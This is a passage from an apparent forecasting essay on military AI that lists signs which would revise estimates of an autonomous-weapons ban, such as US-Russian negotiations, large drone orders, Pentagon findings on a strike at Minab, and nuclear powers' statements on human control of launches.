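Past cases are most reliable as a guide to military AI where they concern people's motives. Officials still protect their budgets, leaders still want to keep the decisions that make them powerful, and governments still prefer bans that restrict their rivals more than themselves. Better software may change what an army can do without changing these motives.

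### Signs that should change the forecast

- **The United States and Russia agree to negotiate a binding text.** This would suggest that they value autonomous weapons less than their positions now imply. It would justify returning to the 36 per cent base rate and raising the other two factors, perhaps to 3/4 and 1/2. The result would be about 14 per cent.
- **Supporters of a treaty begin talks outside the CCW.** That would make a treaty more likely but would hardly affect the chance that the three powers accept one. It would matter more if countries with advanced drone industries, such as Turkey, Israel or South Korea, took part.
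- **A leading power starts to fear that rivals will overtake it.** By Canfil's argument, a government in this position becomes more willing to accept early limits. Officials would probably begin to describe autonomous weapons as a danger to their own troops, as the American military did with lasers in 1995.
- **Armies order large numbers of drones that search for and attack people without a radio link.** Contracts, budgets and official waivers are better evidence than demonstrations or speeches. Large orders would bring wide use forward and create officers and companies with a reason to oppose a ban.
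- **Investigators prove repeated autonomous attacks on people.** Data from a captured drone's computer could show this. Proof would settle the question of adoption, but its effect on a ban could go either way. After 1915 armies came to rely on gas, and the horror of it later helped to produce the protocol of 1925.
- **The Pentagon publishes its findings on Minab.** If they showed that software had proposed the school and that officers had hardly checked it, common rules on human checks would become more likely. If the target came from an old list, the case for rules specific to AI would be weaker.
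- **Armies build careers and doctrine around AI.** Permanent units, regular exercises against a capable opponent and promotion for officers who specialise in AI would show that an army was learning to use it well. The number of user accounts shows much less, as the number of French tanks did in 1940.
- **Nuclear powers change what they say about launch decisions.** If Russia joined the American and Chinese statement, the forecast of continued human control would be somewhat safer. Withdrawal from that statement, or tests of a system that could launch without an officer's approval, should sharply reduce confidence in it.
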